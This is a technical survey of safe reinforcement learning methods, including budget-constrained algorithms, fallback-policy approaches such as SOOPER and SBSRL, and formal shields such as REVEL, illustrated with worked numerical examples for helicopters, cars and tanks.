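| DOPE+ | A safe policy and its cost | H^2.5·S√(AK)/Δ |
| OPSE-LCMDP | A safe policy, a lower bound on its gap, and the features | H⁴√(p⁵K)/Δ |

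### Finding a better safe policy first

The safe policy that an engineer supplies may be only just within budget, even when much safer policies exist. Let ρ be the largest gap between the budget and expected cost that any policy could achieve. The MA-OPS algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) first looks for a policy with a gap close to ρ, then uses it in place of the engineer's policy.

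During the search, MA-OPS keeps two estimates. The optimistic one is the largest gap any policy could have, given the data. The pessimistic one is the smallest gap the current candidate could have. The search ends when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, so the new policy has a gap of at least ρ/2. If the original gap already passes this test, the agent keeps the original policy. Until the search ends, MA-OPS mixes each candidate with the original policy using the coin-toss rule, so all episodes stay within budget with high probability.

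With fixed values of S, A and H, the regret of MA-OPS is at most of order

√K/ρ + 1/(Δρ),

compared with √K/Δ for S-OPS. Suppose that Δ = 0.01, ρ = 0.08 and K is a million. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound falls from 100,000 to 13,750, of which only 1,250 comes from the search.

S-OPS and MA-OPS also allow the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, for instance because someone moves the landing pad, but the dynamics and the cost distribution must stay the same.

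### The least that safety can cost

Stradi and colleagues proved that some of this loss is unavoidable. If an algorithm's total violation without cancellation grows more slowly than √K, then in some environments its regret is at least of order √K/ρ. Another of their algorithms, SV-OPS, achieves a regret bound that doesn't depend on ρ by allowing violations of order √K.

Suppose a fast landing policy has a cost of either 0.100 or 0.102. After 10,000 flights, the standard error of the estimate is 0.003, so the agent can't tell which is true. Because the cost may be 0.102, the agent has to mix in a more cautious policy. If the most cautious policy available has a cost of 0.02, the agent must use it on 2.4% of flights, or about 240 in 10,000. If that policy has a cost of 0.09, the agent must use it on 17% of flights, or about 1,670 in 10,000. When the fast policy's true cost is 0.100, this caution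 is unnecessary, and the lost reward is regret.

Zuo and Stradi proved that the second term of their bound, 1/(Δρ), is also unavoidable for an algorithm that stays within budget in every episode. Their proof uses two promising actions, one safe and one unsafe, that the agent can't initially tell apart. To stay within budget either way, it can try them in only a fraction of episodes of order Δ/ρ. Each try gives information of order ρ², so the agent gains about Δρ per episode and needs on the order of 1/(Δρ) episodes to identify the safe one. MA-OPS therefore has the best possible dependence on K, Δ and ρ, apart from logarithms. The bounds' dependence on the number of states and the length of an episode could still be improved.

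### Learning without a known safe policy

García and Fernández argue that an agent needs outside knowledge to avoid all harm. Müller and colleagues note, in a remark rather than a theorem, that this argument also applies to expected-cost budgets, because whichever policy the agent chooses for the first flight, there could be an environment in which that policy always leads to a hard landing. Stradi and colleagues credit Bernasconi and colleagues (2022) with proving that, even in simple one-step problems, no algorithm can both stay safe with high probability and keep regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes.

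Müller and colleagues instead proved that their damped algorithm limits both the regret and the total violation over K episodes to order K^0.93. In this total, episodes under budget don't offset those over it. The share of episodes that exceed the budget by any fixed amount therefore approaches zero, but halving the bound on this share takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. In their simulations, with settings chosen by experiment, the algorithm did better than the theory predicts.

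*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) gives a much better bound. In long enough training runs, the total violation, without letting episodes under budget offset those over it, stays constant up to logarithmic factors, while the regret is at most of order K^(5/6). The algorithm aims for a cost slightly below the budget and reduces this safety margin as it learns. Violations can still happen, mainly in the early episodes.

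Stradi and colleagues keep the total violation constant by confining violations to an initial search. Their algorithm, CV-OPS, requires that some policy be strictly within budget, but the user doesn't have to supply it. CV-OPS searches for such a policy, exceeding the budget if necessary, and then runs S-OPS with the policy it has found. The length of the search doesn't depend on K, but the bound on it is proportional to 1/ρ⁴. This factor is about 24,000 for ρ = 0.08 and 100 million for ρ = 0.01. For a helicopter, an engineer could make the search unnecessary by providing a slow landing policy.

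Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper has a second algorithm, for an agent that knows the cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. The algorithm keeps the cumulative violation below a constant for any number of episodes. This guarantee is weaker than that of CV-OPS because episodes under budget can offset episodes over budget, so the theorem doesn't rule out a helicopter that alternates between reckless and overcautious flights.

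If only the final policy has to be safe, a bound on the cumulative violation may be enough. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) calculate how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. If the final policy may exceed the budget by up to ε, the agent needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as without a budget. If the policy must not exceed the budget at all, this rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²), which is about a hundred times as many when H = 10 steps per episode and ρ = 1. Their algorithm limits only the total violation during training, and episodes under budget can offset episodes over it, so it suits an agent that trains in a simulator better than one that learns on a real helicopter.

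## Learning unknown dynamics with a fallback policy

Most of the budget algorithms above keep a record for every combination of state, action and step. This works for a task with 20 states, but a helicopter's position, tilt and speed vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state. The agent therefore needs a model that applies what it learned in one state to similar states.

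Write the unknown dynamics as

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + noise.

After n episodes, the model gives a prediction μ_n(s, a) of the next state and an uncertainty σ_n(s, a). The confidence set F_n contains every function that stays within β·σ_n of the prediction for all states and actions. The margin β·σ_n is like the rover's error margins, but applies to the next state instead of the safety of a cell. For example, if the predicted height is 2.00 m, σ_n is 0.04 m and β is 2.5, the functions in the set give next heights between 1.90 m and 2.10 m.

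As in the earlier budget algorithms, the agent evaluates each policy by its pessimistic cost and needs a fallback policy whose pessimistic cost is within budget from the start. Here, a policy's pessimistic cost is its expected cost under the worst model in the set.

This approach goes back to control theory. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended safe exploration to continuous states using Lyapunov functions, which score each state by its distance from a target and certify a policy if the score always falls. Wendl and colleagues note that the method required a manual reset after every step, and a grid over all the states, which is impractical with many variables. In 2018, Koller and colleagues combined learned models with predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. If the controller finds no new safe plan, a backup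 policy keeps the system safe. Planning at every step takes a lot of computation, and Wendl and colleagues note that such methods lack a proof that they find a near-optimal policy.

### SOOPER: testing each action against the fallback

Wendl and colleagues let a new policy control the robot for as long as the fallback could still finish the episode within budget. Before each action, their algorithm SOOPER checks whether

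C_t + γ^t · Q_n(s_t, a_t) < d.

C_t is the discounted cost so far, and Q_n(s_t, a_t) is the pessimistic expected cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy. If their sum is below the budget d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

Suppose a car has a cost budget of 10 and has already incurred a cost of 4. At step 22, with γ = 0.99, the discount factor γ^t is 0.80. The new policy proposes an action with a pessimistic cost-to-go of 6. The sum is 4 + 0.80 × 6 = 8.8, which is within the budget, so the car takes the action. If the cost-to-go were 9, the sum would be 11.2, which exceeds the budget, and the fallback policy would take over.

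The new policy therefore doesn't have to be safe by itself. It can also visit states that the fallback would never enter, as long as the fallback can handle them.

The safety proof works by induction. The fallback is within budget at the start under every model in the initial set. Each time an action passes the test, the expected cost of falling back at the next step is also within budget, so the agent can always switch to the fallback safely. The proof requires that once the fallback takes over, it stays in control until the end of the episode.

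Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, expected cost stays within budget in every episode. It makes four main assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, with the same variance throughout.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change no faster than known limits.
- The dynamics have a norm of at most a known B relative to the kernel, as in the rover's case.
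- The fallback stays within budget under every model in the initial confidence set.

The failure probability δ covers all episodes jointly, since the proof assumes that the true dynamics lie in every confidence set.

### Lucky runs and the size of the penalty

The switching rule seems to have a flaw when chance has a large effect on costs. Suppose the budget is 1, costs are undiscounted and the agent knows the dynamics exactly. The fallback drives a car the long way round at no cost. The new policy would take a shortcut, which leads to clear ground half the time and rough ground otherwise. The fallback would then cost nothing from clear ground and 1.8 from rough ground. The average is 0.9, which is within the budget, so the shortcut passes the test.

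On the rough ground, the fallback takes over and the run costs 1.8. On the clear ground, the cost so far is still zero, so the new policy may take another action that costs 0.9. The average cost is then (1.8 + 0.9)/2 = 1.35, which is over budget. The proof uses the average cost from the previous test to bound the cost of runs in which the fallback takes over, but the fallback takes over mainly in unlucky runs.

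This problem disappears if the dynamics and the starting state are not random, and it is probably small for a robot with little noise. One possible fix is to keep a running total of the expected cost each action adds compared with the fallback, and to block any action that would take the total above d minus the fallback's own expected cost. The shortcut would then use up 0.9 of the budget of 1, even in runs where it ends well.

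The pessimistic cost raises a second difficulty. Finding the worst model in the set is too hard to compute, so SOOPER follows the model's predictions and adds a penalty of λ‖σ_n‖ to the cost of every step. The theorem requires

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d_x) · β/σ_w,

where d_x is the number of state variables, σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the highest cost of a step or the kernel's maximum, whichever is larger. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, seven state variables, β = 2.5 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is about 9,000. The total penalty for a run then stays below 1 only if the model's uncertainty is around one millionth at every step.

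With such a large penalty, nearly every proposed action would fail the test, and the agent would run only the fallback. In practice, λ needs tuning. When Wendl and colleagues varied it on a cart-pole task, higher values kept costs within budget more reliably, while lower values led to more reward.

### How early termination steers learning

SOOPER trains the new policy on simulated runs from its learned model, where accidents do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the fallback would take over in reality. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from that state.

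For example, suppose a simulated car earns a reward of 20 and then drives so close to an obstacle that the fallback would take over. If the fallback would earn at least 30 from there, the run counts as 50. Another policy swings a little wider, never triggers the fallback and earns 60. Training therefore favours the wider turn, and nobody has to choose a penalty for triggering the fallback. Earlier methods that ended runs in this way left the user to choose the final reward.

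Without early termination, costs stayed high on the cart-pole task and a simulated race car, and the agent did not reach the best safe performance. With early termination, the agent triggered the fallback less and less often.

The fallback can also speed up learning. In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal that a simulated robot had to reach, from 0.3 to 0.15. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal, which also served as its fallback. A version with a hand-written braking policy as its fallback also stayed within budget but learned more slowly. Agents trained from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes.

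To improve its model, SOOPER adds a bonus to the simulated reward for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain. An earlier algorithm from the same group, ActSafe (2025), ignores reward while it explores for the first few episodes, then maximises it. ActSafe has guarantees for safety and for the final policy, but it may collect very little reward during exploration.

SOOPER's regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^3.5·√N, where Γ is the information gain after about N·ln N measurements. This bound is weak for a robot with seven state variables and two controls. The usual limit on Γ for a smooth kernel then grows as the tenth power of the logarithm of the number of measurements, so the regret bound grows faster than the number of episodes until about 10^29 episodes.

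The fallback also limits what the agent can eventually learn. If the fallback incurs a higher cost than the best policy in some states, SOOPER may have to avoid those states permanently. It then finds only the best policy among those that always allow a safe fallback.

### SBSRL: checking a sample of models

Another way to avoid searching for the worst model is to check a random sample of models. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm called SBSRL that works as follows:

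1. Before training, draw M complete models of the dynamics at random from a Gaussian process.
2. After each episode, update the error margins. Wherever a sampled model lies outside them, move it to the nearest edge.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward among those with an expected cost of at most d − Δ_ζ under all M models.

The safety margin Δ_ζ allows for the difference between the real dynamics and the closest sampled model. If at least one model is within ζ of the real dynamics for all states and actions, a policy that passes the test is safe under the real dynamics. SBSRL evaluates whole policies before running them and doesn't switch during an episode, so lucky runs can't cause the problem described above. It still needs enough prior knowledge to ensure that at least one policy is safe under every initial model.

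To contain a close model with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ))).

Here exp(−φ) is the chance that a random function from the Gaussian process, centred on zero, stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The term B²/2 allows for the distance between the true dynamics and the prior prediction. All d_x state variables have to match in the same sample, so M grows exponentially with d_x. For δ = 5%, B = 1 and φ = 3, the formula gives:

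| State variables | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98 |
| 2 | 3,284 |
| 4 | 3.6 million |
| 7 | 130 billion |

Even φ = 3 is optimistic, because the theorem requires ζ to be less than σ_w·Δ/(√d_x·T²·C_max), where Δ is the gap between the budget and the cost of a known safe policy, T is the number of steps, and C_max is the highest cost of a step. With σ_w = 0.1, Δ = 1, d_x = 4, T = 100 and C_max = 1, ζ must be below five millionths. If the kernel equals 1 at each point, the chance that a random function is that close to zero at even a single point is about four in a million. This makes φ at least 12.4, and the sample would need almost 10^23 models.

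Vignola and colleagues used 30 models with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. With φ = 3 and four state variables, the formula guarantees only a 0.0025% chance that at least one of 30 models is close to the true dynamics. They describe the formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples than it requires are enough in practice. This may well be right, because a sampled model can give a useful warning without matching the true dynamics everywhere, but the published guarantee doesn't apply to a sample of 30.

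When the sample is large enough, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ accounts for the risk that no sampled model is close to the true one, and the other accounts for errors in the confidence sets. Vignola and colleagues state that the guarantee covers all episodes and the final policy simultaneously.

SBSRL explores by requiring each policy to visit states whose total uncertainty is at least a set minimum. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the requirement changes nothing. Once no safe policy can meet the requirement, the model is accurate enough for all of them, and training ends. The final policy is near-optimal among the safe policies reachable from the starting ones through gradual safe changes. As with the rover, training cannot reach a better policy on the far side of an unsafe region.

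### Tests with Gaussian processes

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. In five repetitions of each task, SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode and earned near-optimal rewards. A version that checked only the model's average prediction went over budget on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe, which only explored for their first three or five episodes.

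In these main experiments, however, each model's next state is drawn independently at random at every step, not computed from one fixed function. Vignola and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover this shortcut. The shortcut could hide some dangers, because independent errors partly cancel. An error of 0.1 in the same direction at each of 100 steps adds up to 10, whereas 100 independent errors of that size typically add up to about 1.

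They also compared the shortcut with methods that draw complete functions. On both tasks, the shortcut and the version covered by the theorem stayed within the budget and earned similar rewards. A third version, which draws new functions after each episode, slightly exceeded the budget on the cart-pole task. The reported averages are consistent with one of the five repetitions exceeding the budget of 1.5, by about 0.13 in its worst run.

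### Neural networks in place of Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes become slow as measurements accumulate, so both papers use neural networks for larger tasks. They train an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained on the same data, and use the disagreement between the networks' predictions as the uncertainty.

No theorem comparable to Chowdhury and Gopalan's guarantees an ensemble's error margins. Suppose five networks trained on data from a car driving on dry roads all predict that it stops within two metres. If they make the same prediction on ice, their disagreement is close to zero even though the error is large.

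SOOPER's safety theorem applies to any model, including an ensemble, whose confidence sets contain the true dynamics, but nobody has proved that an ensemble's sets do. Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were reliable in their experiments, and mention that designers can use data to correct such estimates afterwards. This correction helps most in states like those in the data, but safe exploration depends on the estimates for states the agent has not visited yet.

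Vignola and colleagues acknowledge the gap more explicitly, describing the neural version of SBSRL as an empirical heuristic. They say the theorems for Gaussian processes do not apply to it, since nothing ensures that at least one of its networks is close to the true dynamics.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with five repetitions each, using fallback policies from simulators with slightly wrong dynamics. They compared it with SAILR, which also relies on a backup policy, and with two standard budget methods that have no guarantee during training. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks, and earned at least as much reward as any rival that also stayed within budget.

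The estimate of each policy's expected cost comes from 128 runs. This is enough to detect frequent violations, but 28% of such batches would miss an accident that happens in 1% of runs. The experiments use undiscounted costs, which is stricter than the discounted cost in the theorem.

SOOPER also stayed within budget when its fallback policy was trained on two million recorded steps instead of in a simulator, and when the agent had to balance the pole using camera images. To test the assumption of Gaussian noise, Wendl and colleagues added uniform random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The fallback policies had not been trained with such errors, but SOOPER still stayed within budget.

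Vignola and colleagues compared the neural version of SBSRL with SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, they trained five starting policies from recorded data and ran SBSRL five times from each. SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode and earned more reward than the other safe algorithms. MBPO, which has the same basic design but no safety precautions, went over budget on some tasks. Wendl co-authored both papers, so SOOPER probably ran as its designers intended.

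With SBSRL, five networks were enough to keep the cart-pole task within budget. Adding more networks lowered costs further but slightly reduced performance.

### On a real race car

Both teams also trained a remote-controlled race car. The car has to reach a goal behind three tyres, and the controller chooses its actions 60 times a second. The task is difficult because the car responds late and the position measurements arrive late.

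Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from a policy trained in a physics simulator and continued training on the real car. The measured costs stayed within budget throughout all five repetitions. By the end of training, the reward was roughly twice that of the original policy.

For SBSRL, Vignola and colleagues first collected 25,000 real measurements (about seven minutes of driving) with a safe but slow policy. Because of the delays, the model's input included the five most recent states and actions, or 45 numbers. They then trained the car for 75 episodes, with three repetitions. SBSRL earned more reward than the starting policy and kept costs within budget, while a version that used only the average prediction of its networks had higher costs.

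The cost in the SBSRL experiment was the kinetic energy the car lost when it hit the tyres, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact, so a drive could stay within budget and still include a collision. The number of drives is also small for a safety test. Even if none of SBSRL's 225 training drives had exceeded the budget, this would show only that the average violation probability was at most about 1.3%, at 95% confidence.

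### PLS: tuning two numbers on the real system

An agent can learn a flexible policy from recorded data and adjust only a few settings in the real world, instead of learning a model of the dynamics. Wachi and colleagues call their version Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS).

They first train a constrained decision transformer, a neural network that chooses actions based on past events and on targets for the episode's total reward and total cost. The network learns which actions led to similar totals in the recordings. During an episode, the agent subtracts each reward and cost from the corresponding target. If the cost target is 10 and the first few steps cost 3, the target for the rest of the episode is 7.

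Wachi and colleagues found that the actual cost could be well above or well below the cost target, by an amount that varied between tasks and between trained networks. Setting the target equal to the budget, the obvious choice, therefore does not ensure that the cost stays within the budget.

PLS therefore leaves the network unchanged and searches for better targets. It uses Gaussian processes to predict the actual reward and cost for each pair of targets, and tries only pairs that are safe with high probability. SafeOpt chooses settings for a medical device in a similar way. Suppose the budget is 10 and a cost target of 4 leads to an actual cost of 6. The agent can then try slightly higher targets, as long as the upper bound on the actual cost stays below 10.

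The search involves only two numbers, however many state variables the robot has, so it is much easier than learning the dynamics. However, the agent can discover only behaviours that the trained network can produce.

To justify the use of Gaussian processes, Wachi and colleagues analyse the difference between the targets and the actual totals. Write z for the pair of targets, J(z) for the actual expected reward and cost, H for the number of steps per episode and n for the number of recorded episodes. Their theorem shows that

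J(z) ≈ z + (H²/√n)·F(z),

where F is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. The approximation leaves out a small bias and a term that shrinks faster than 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are almost deterministic, that the recordings include episodes with totals close to the targets, and that the network can represent the right policy.

The theorem mainly shows that the difference between the actual cost and the target varies smoothly with the targets, which allows the agent to learn it from a few real episodes. It doesn't guarantee that the difference is small. With 100 steps per episode and 10,000 recorded episodes, the factor H²/√n is 100, the highest possible cost of an episode, and reducing it to 1 would take 100 million recorded episodes. The difference also depends on the size of F, so it may be much smaller.

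Wachi and colleagues also prove that PLS finds near-optimal targets while staying safe with high probability, and they report that it outperformed the baselines in safety and reward. PLS uses Gaussian processes for everything it learns in the real world, so its implementation follows its theory more closely than the neural versions of SOOPER and SBSRL follow theirs. But the Gaussian process describes the difference exactly only as the number of recordings approaches infinity. With a finite number, the safety margins would also have to cover the terms left out of the approximation.

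## Worst-case guarantees during training

The rover, the budget algorithms and SOOPER all learn about danger from data, so their guarantees can fail if the data are misleading. An agent with a correct environment model can have a worst-case guarantee from its first action to its last. A shield can provide this guarantee by checking each action, without verifying the network. Verifying every new policy before it acts could be too slow, because training changes a network thousands of times and a single verification can take minutes or hours.

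### Computing the safe actions in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent tries to avoid a violation, and the environment may respond with any next state that the model allows. A state is dangerous if the environment can force a violation from there, whatever the agent does. A computer finds these states by working backwards from the unsafe set S_U:

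D_0 = S_U

D_{k+1} = D_k ∪ { s : for every action a, P#(s, a) contains a state in D_k }

Here P#(s, a) is again the set of next states that the model allows. If there are finitely many states, the sets eventually stop growing, and D is the last one. An action is safe if none of its possible next states is in D, and the shield blocks every other action. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the model, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

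In one example, a hot water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed one lets in nothing. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. A level of 98 litres is dangerous if the valve has to stay open for one more second, because the level could reach 100. The same is true of 96 litres with two seconds left and 94 litres with three. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. The tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

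Every state outside D has at least one safe action, since otherwise it would belong to D, and a safe action never leads into D. An agent that starts outside D and takes only safe actions therefore never enters D. This holds however the agent chooses among the safe actions, so with the shield, a network with random weights is as safe as a fully trained one. If each π_i includes the shield, Safe(π_i) holds for every policy in the learning process.

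A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or it can let the agent choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. If the shield replaces actions, the designer has to decide whether the agent learns from a punishment for its proposal or from the reward for the replacement. In both cases the trained network may still propose unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training.

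Punishing an agent for proposing unsafe actions can also hurt its performance. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only agent that found the best route was one that ranked three actions at each step and received no punishment. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) found that punishing unsafe proposals lowered the agent's overall performance and didn't steer it away from unsafe states.

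Shields often speed up learning. In a simulation where a car had to drive around a block, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone alongside a second drone that their model treated as actively trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time, because it didn't have to learn collision avoidance. A shield can also slow learning by keeping the agent away from states where it might have learned something useful.

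Designers can leave out of the model anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle models with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

### Monitors for continuous systems

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a computer can't list all its states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses a theorem prover instead. An engineer describes the physics with equations and proves that certain control choices are always safe. The proof yields a monitor, a formula that the agent evaluates before it acts.

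Fulton and colleagues give the example of a car at position x that approaches a stop sign at position m with speed v. It can accelerate at a rate of A, brake at a rate of b, and choose again after at most Δt seconds. The monitor always allows braking, but it allows acceleration only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(A·Δt² + 2v·Δt).

This condition ensures that the car can accelerate for one full interval and still stop in time. At 20 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and Δt = 0.1, the sign must be at least 42.8 metres away.

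The proof depends on the value of b, the car's braking rate. If the road is wet, for example, the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared. If it then accelerates when the sign is 42.8 metres away, it will have 40.8 metres left but need 51 to stop, so it will pass the sign at about 9 metres per second.

Fulton and Platzer's agent therefore compares what happens with what the model predicts. If the two disagree, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model describes correctly. The safety proof doesn't cover the agent while reality differs from the model. Fulton and colleagues write that this kind of correction seems to work when the errors are small and intermittent, but isn't very principled.

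In a follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer consider several possible models. The agent takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and drops a model when observations contradict it. If b could be 4 or 5, the car may at first accelerate only if it is at least 53 metres from the sign. Once a braking manoeuvre rules out 4, the limit falls to 42.8 metres. The guarantee still requires one of the models to be correct.

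### How REVEL updates its shield

A shield computed before training can restrict the agent more than necessary, because it takes no account of what the agent learns. Anderson and colleagues address this with REVEL, an algorithm that improves the shield during training. Its policy has three parts: a neural network f, a simple fallback policy g, and an invariant φ that proves g safe. In state s, the agent takes the action

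f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise.

If the agent is in φ, it stays there whether it takes the network's action or follows the fallback policy. The network's action is used only if all its possible outcomes lie in φ, and the fallback policy keeps the agent in φ because φ is its invariant.

In the example of the helicopter between two walls, the next position is x + u + w, with gusts w of up to 0.1 metres, and the fallback u = −0.5x has the invariant [−1, 1]. At x = 0.3, the network outputs u = 0.5. The next position would be between 0.7 and 0.9, which is inside the invariant, so the helicopter takes the action. At x = 0.6, the same action could lead to any position from 1.0 to 1.2, so the fallback takes over with u = −0.3. The rejected action would have been harmless, because the walls are at ±1.5 metres. The larger interval [−1.5, 1.5] is also an invariant of this fallback, and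 using it would have allowed the action.

Anderson and colleagues built the model P# for each task by hand from its physics. Where the physics involved a curve, such as a sine, they bounded it above and below with straight-line segments, so the model still covered every possible next state. These bounds made the model less precise but much easier to verify.

REVEL starts from a fallback policy written by hand, with a proof that it is safe, and then repeats three steps:

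1. Lifting: train a network f to imitate the fallback g.
2. Updating: improve f with ordinary reinforcement learning, while g and φ stay the same.
3. Projecting: look for a new fallback that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible, and prove that it is safe.

None of these steps requires verifying a network. To check a proposed action, the agent runs the network once and tests whether the possible next states lie in φ. Verifying the whole network would require bounding its output over all the states it might encounter. In REVEL, only the fallback needs to be verified this way. The fallback is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the states into regions and applies a linear rule in each.

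For each region, the projection step finds a box of values for the rule's coefficients and proves that every rule in the box is safe. It then adjusts the coefficients to bring the rule closer to the network's behaviour, moving them back into the box if they leave it. Each proof covers only a small range of coefficients, but repeating the process can take the rule far from where it started.

When the fallback takes over, the action doesn't depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from that action. REVEL's regret bound therefore grows with the probability that the fallback takes over. The bound assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, which is a considerable simplification.

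### REVEL's results from 2020

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. They compared it with DDPG, a standard algorithm that received a penalty for violations, and CPO, which tries to keep expected cost within a budget during training. The table gives the average number of violations per training run for DDPG and CPO, and the time REVEL needed.

| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL training time | Share spent on the shield |
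|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 2.0 h | 74% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 2.9 h | 91% |
| Road, 2D | 113.4 | 70.8 | 5.7 h | 95% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 3.8 h | 93% |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 7.3 h | 96% |
| Obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 8.9 h | 87% |
| Obstacle 2 | 96 | 118.6 | 7.2 h | 83% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 0.4 h | 8% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 0.3 h | 5% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 5.6 h | 78% |

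DDPG and CPO each violated the safety constraint on eight of the ten tasks. CPO is meant for safe exploration, yet it had over a hundred times as many violations as DDPG on the pendulum task. REVEL's proofs rule out any violation under its models.

This safety usually didn't reduce performance much. REVEL did about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks. It did better than CPO on four and slightly worse on two. It also beat a version with a fixed shield on four tasks, by a wide margin on the noisy road and the mountain car. In the cruise control task, where a car must follow another as closely as possible, the DDPG and CPO policies crashed into the lead car. The fixed-shield version braked early, while REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

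The main drawback was computing time. Safety was simple to prove for the pendulum and cruise control, but on the other eight tasks REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time computing new shields. Verifying the networks directly would have been worse. Anderson and colleagues report that the best verifiers of the time couldn't verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour.

Verifiers have improved since 2020, and CORA took 33 seconds for its quadrotor proof in 2026. Even at that speed, verifying 10,000 successive policies would take almost four days, so checking actions is still much faster than verifying every network.

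Researchers have developed other kinds of shield for continuous systems. Könighofer and colleagues list methods that divide the states into small cells or compute reachable sets for nonlinear dynamics, as well as early applications in robotics and autonomous driving. They still describe the amount of computation required as an open research problem.

### Rare failures and wrong models

Anderson and colleagues argue for worst-case guarantees because even an improbable failure can be catastrophic. This argument is stronger during training, when an agent may take millions of actions. Fulton and colleagues add that statistical testing is impractical for self-driving cars because it would take an unrealistic amount of driving and would have to be repeated after even a slight modification. A shield's proof remains valid after any change to the network, but new brakes could invalidate it as easily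 as they could invalidate a statistical test, because they change the model of the car.

The main objection to worst-case guarantees is that they require a correct P# before training starts. An agent often has to learn because nobody has a good model of its environment. An engineer can widen P# as a precaution, but if it is too wide, no action can be guaranteed safe. For example, if a drone's sensors may fail at any moment and the model allows them to fail all the time, the engineer can't guarantee a safe takeoff.

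Könighofer and colleagues recommend probabilistic shields for such cases. These shields use a model with known probabilities and allow an action if the agent could then keep the probability of a violation within the next h steps to at most ε. In one test, a drone flew near buildings, and the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell. With h = 20 and ε at 3% or 5%, the drone could fly between the buildings. It learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield or with ε = 0, which forced a long detour.

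However, the threshold ε doesn't limit the probability of a violation over a whole run. Suppose a risky action has a 10% chance of a crash, a cautious one has none, and ε is 10%. The shield allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could always be cautious afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action four times crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. SOOPER's switching rule has a similar problem with lucky runs. A stricter shield could track the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues note that such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

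### When the agent learns the model

An agent that doesn't know P# can build it from data. Let F_n be the confidence set of possible dynamics after n episodes, and suppose that noise never exceeds W. The agent can then use

P#_n(s, a) = { f(s, a) + w : f ∈ F_n, |w| ≤ W }

in the same test as REVEL. If the true dynamics lie in every F_n, then P#_n contains every next state that can really occur, and the worst-case proof applies. The true dynamics lie in every F_n with probability at least 1 − δ, so

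P( no unsafe state during training ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The agent also needs a fallback policy and an invariant that work for all the dynamics in the first set. SOOPER uses the same idea to limit expected cost.

Suppose the helicopter's next position is x + ku + w, where k, the strength of its response to the controls, is unknown. Early data show only that k is between 0.5 and 1.5. The fallback u = −0.5x still keeps the helicopter within [−1, 1] for all these values. At x = 0.3, the proposed action u = 0.5 could take the helicopter to 1.15, so the shield blocks it. Once more data narrow k to between 0.8 and 1.2, the furthest the helicopter could go is 1.0, so the shield allows the action without relaxing its safety limit.

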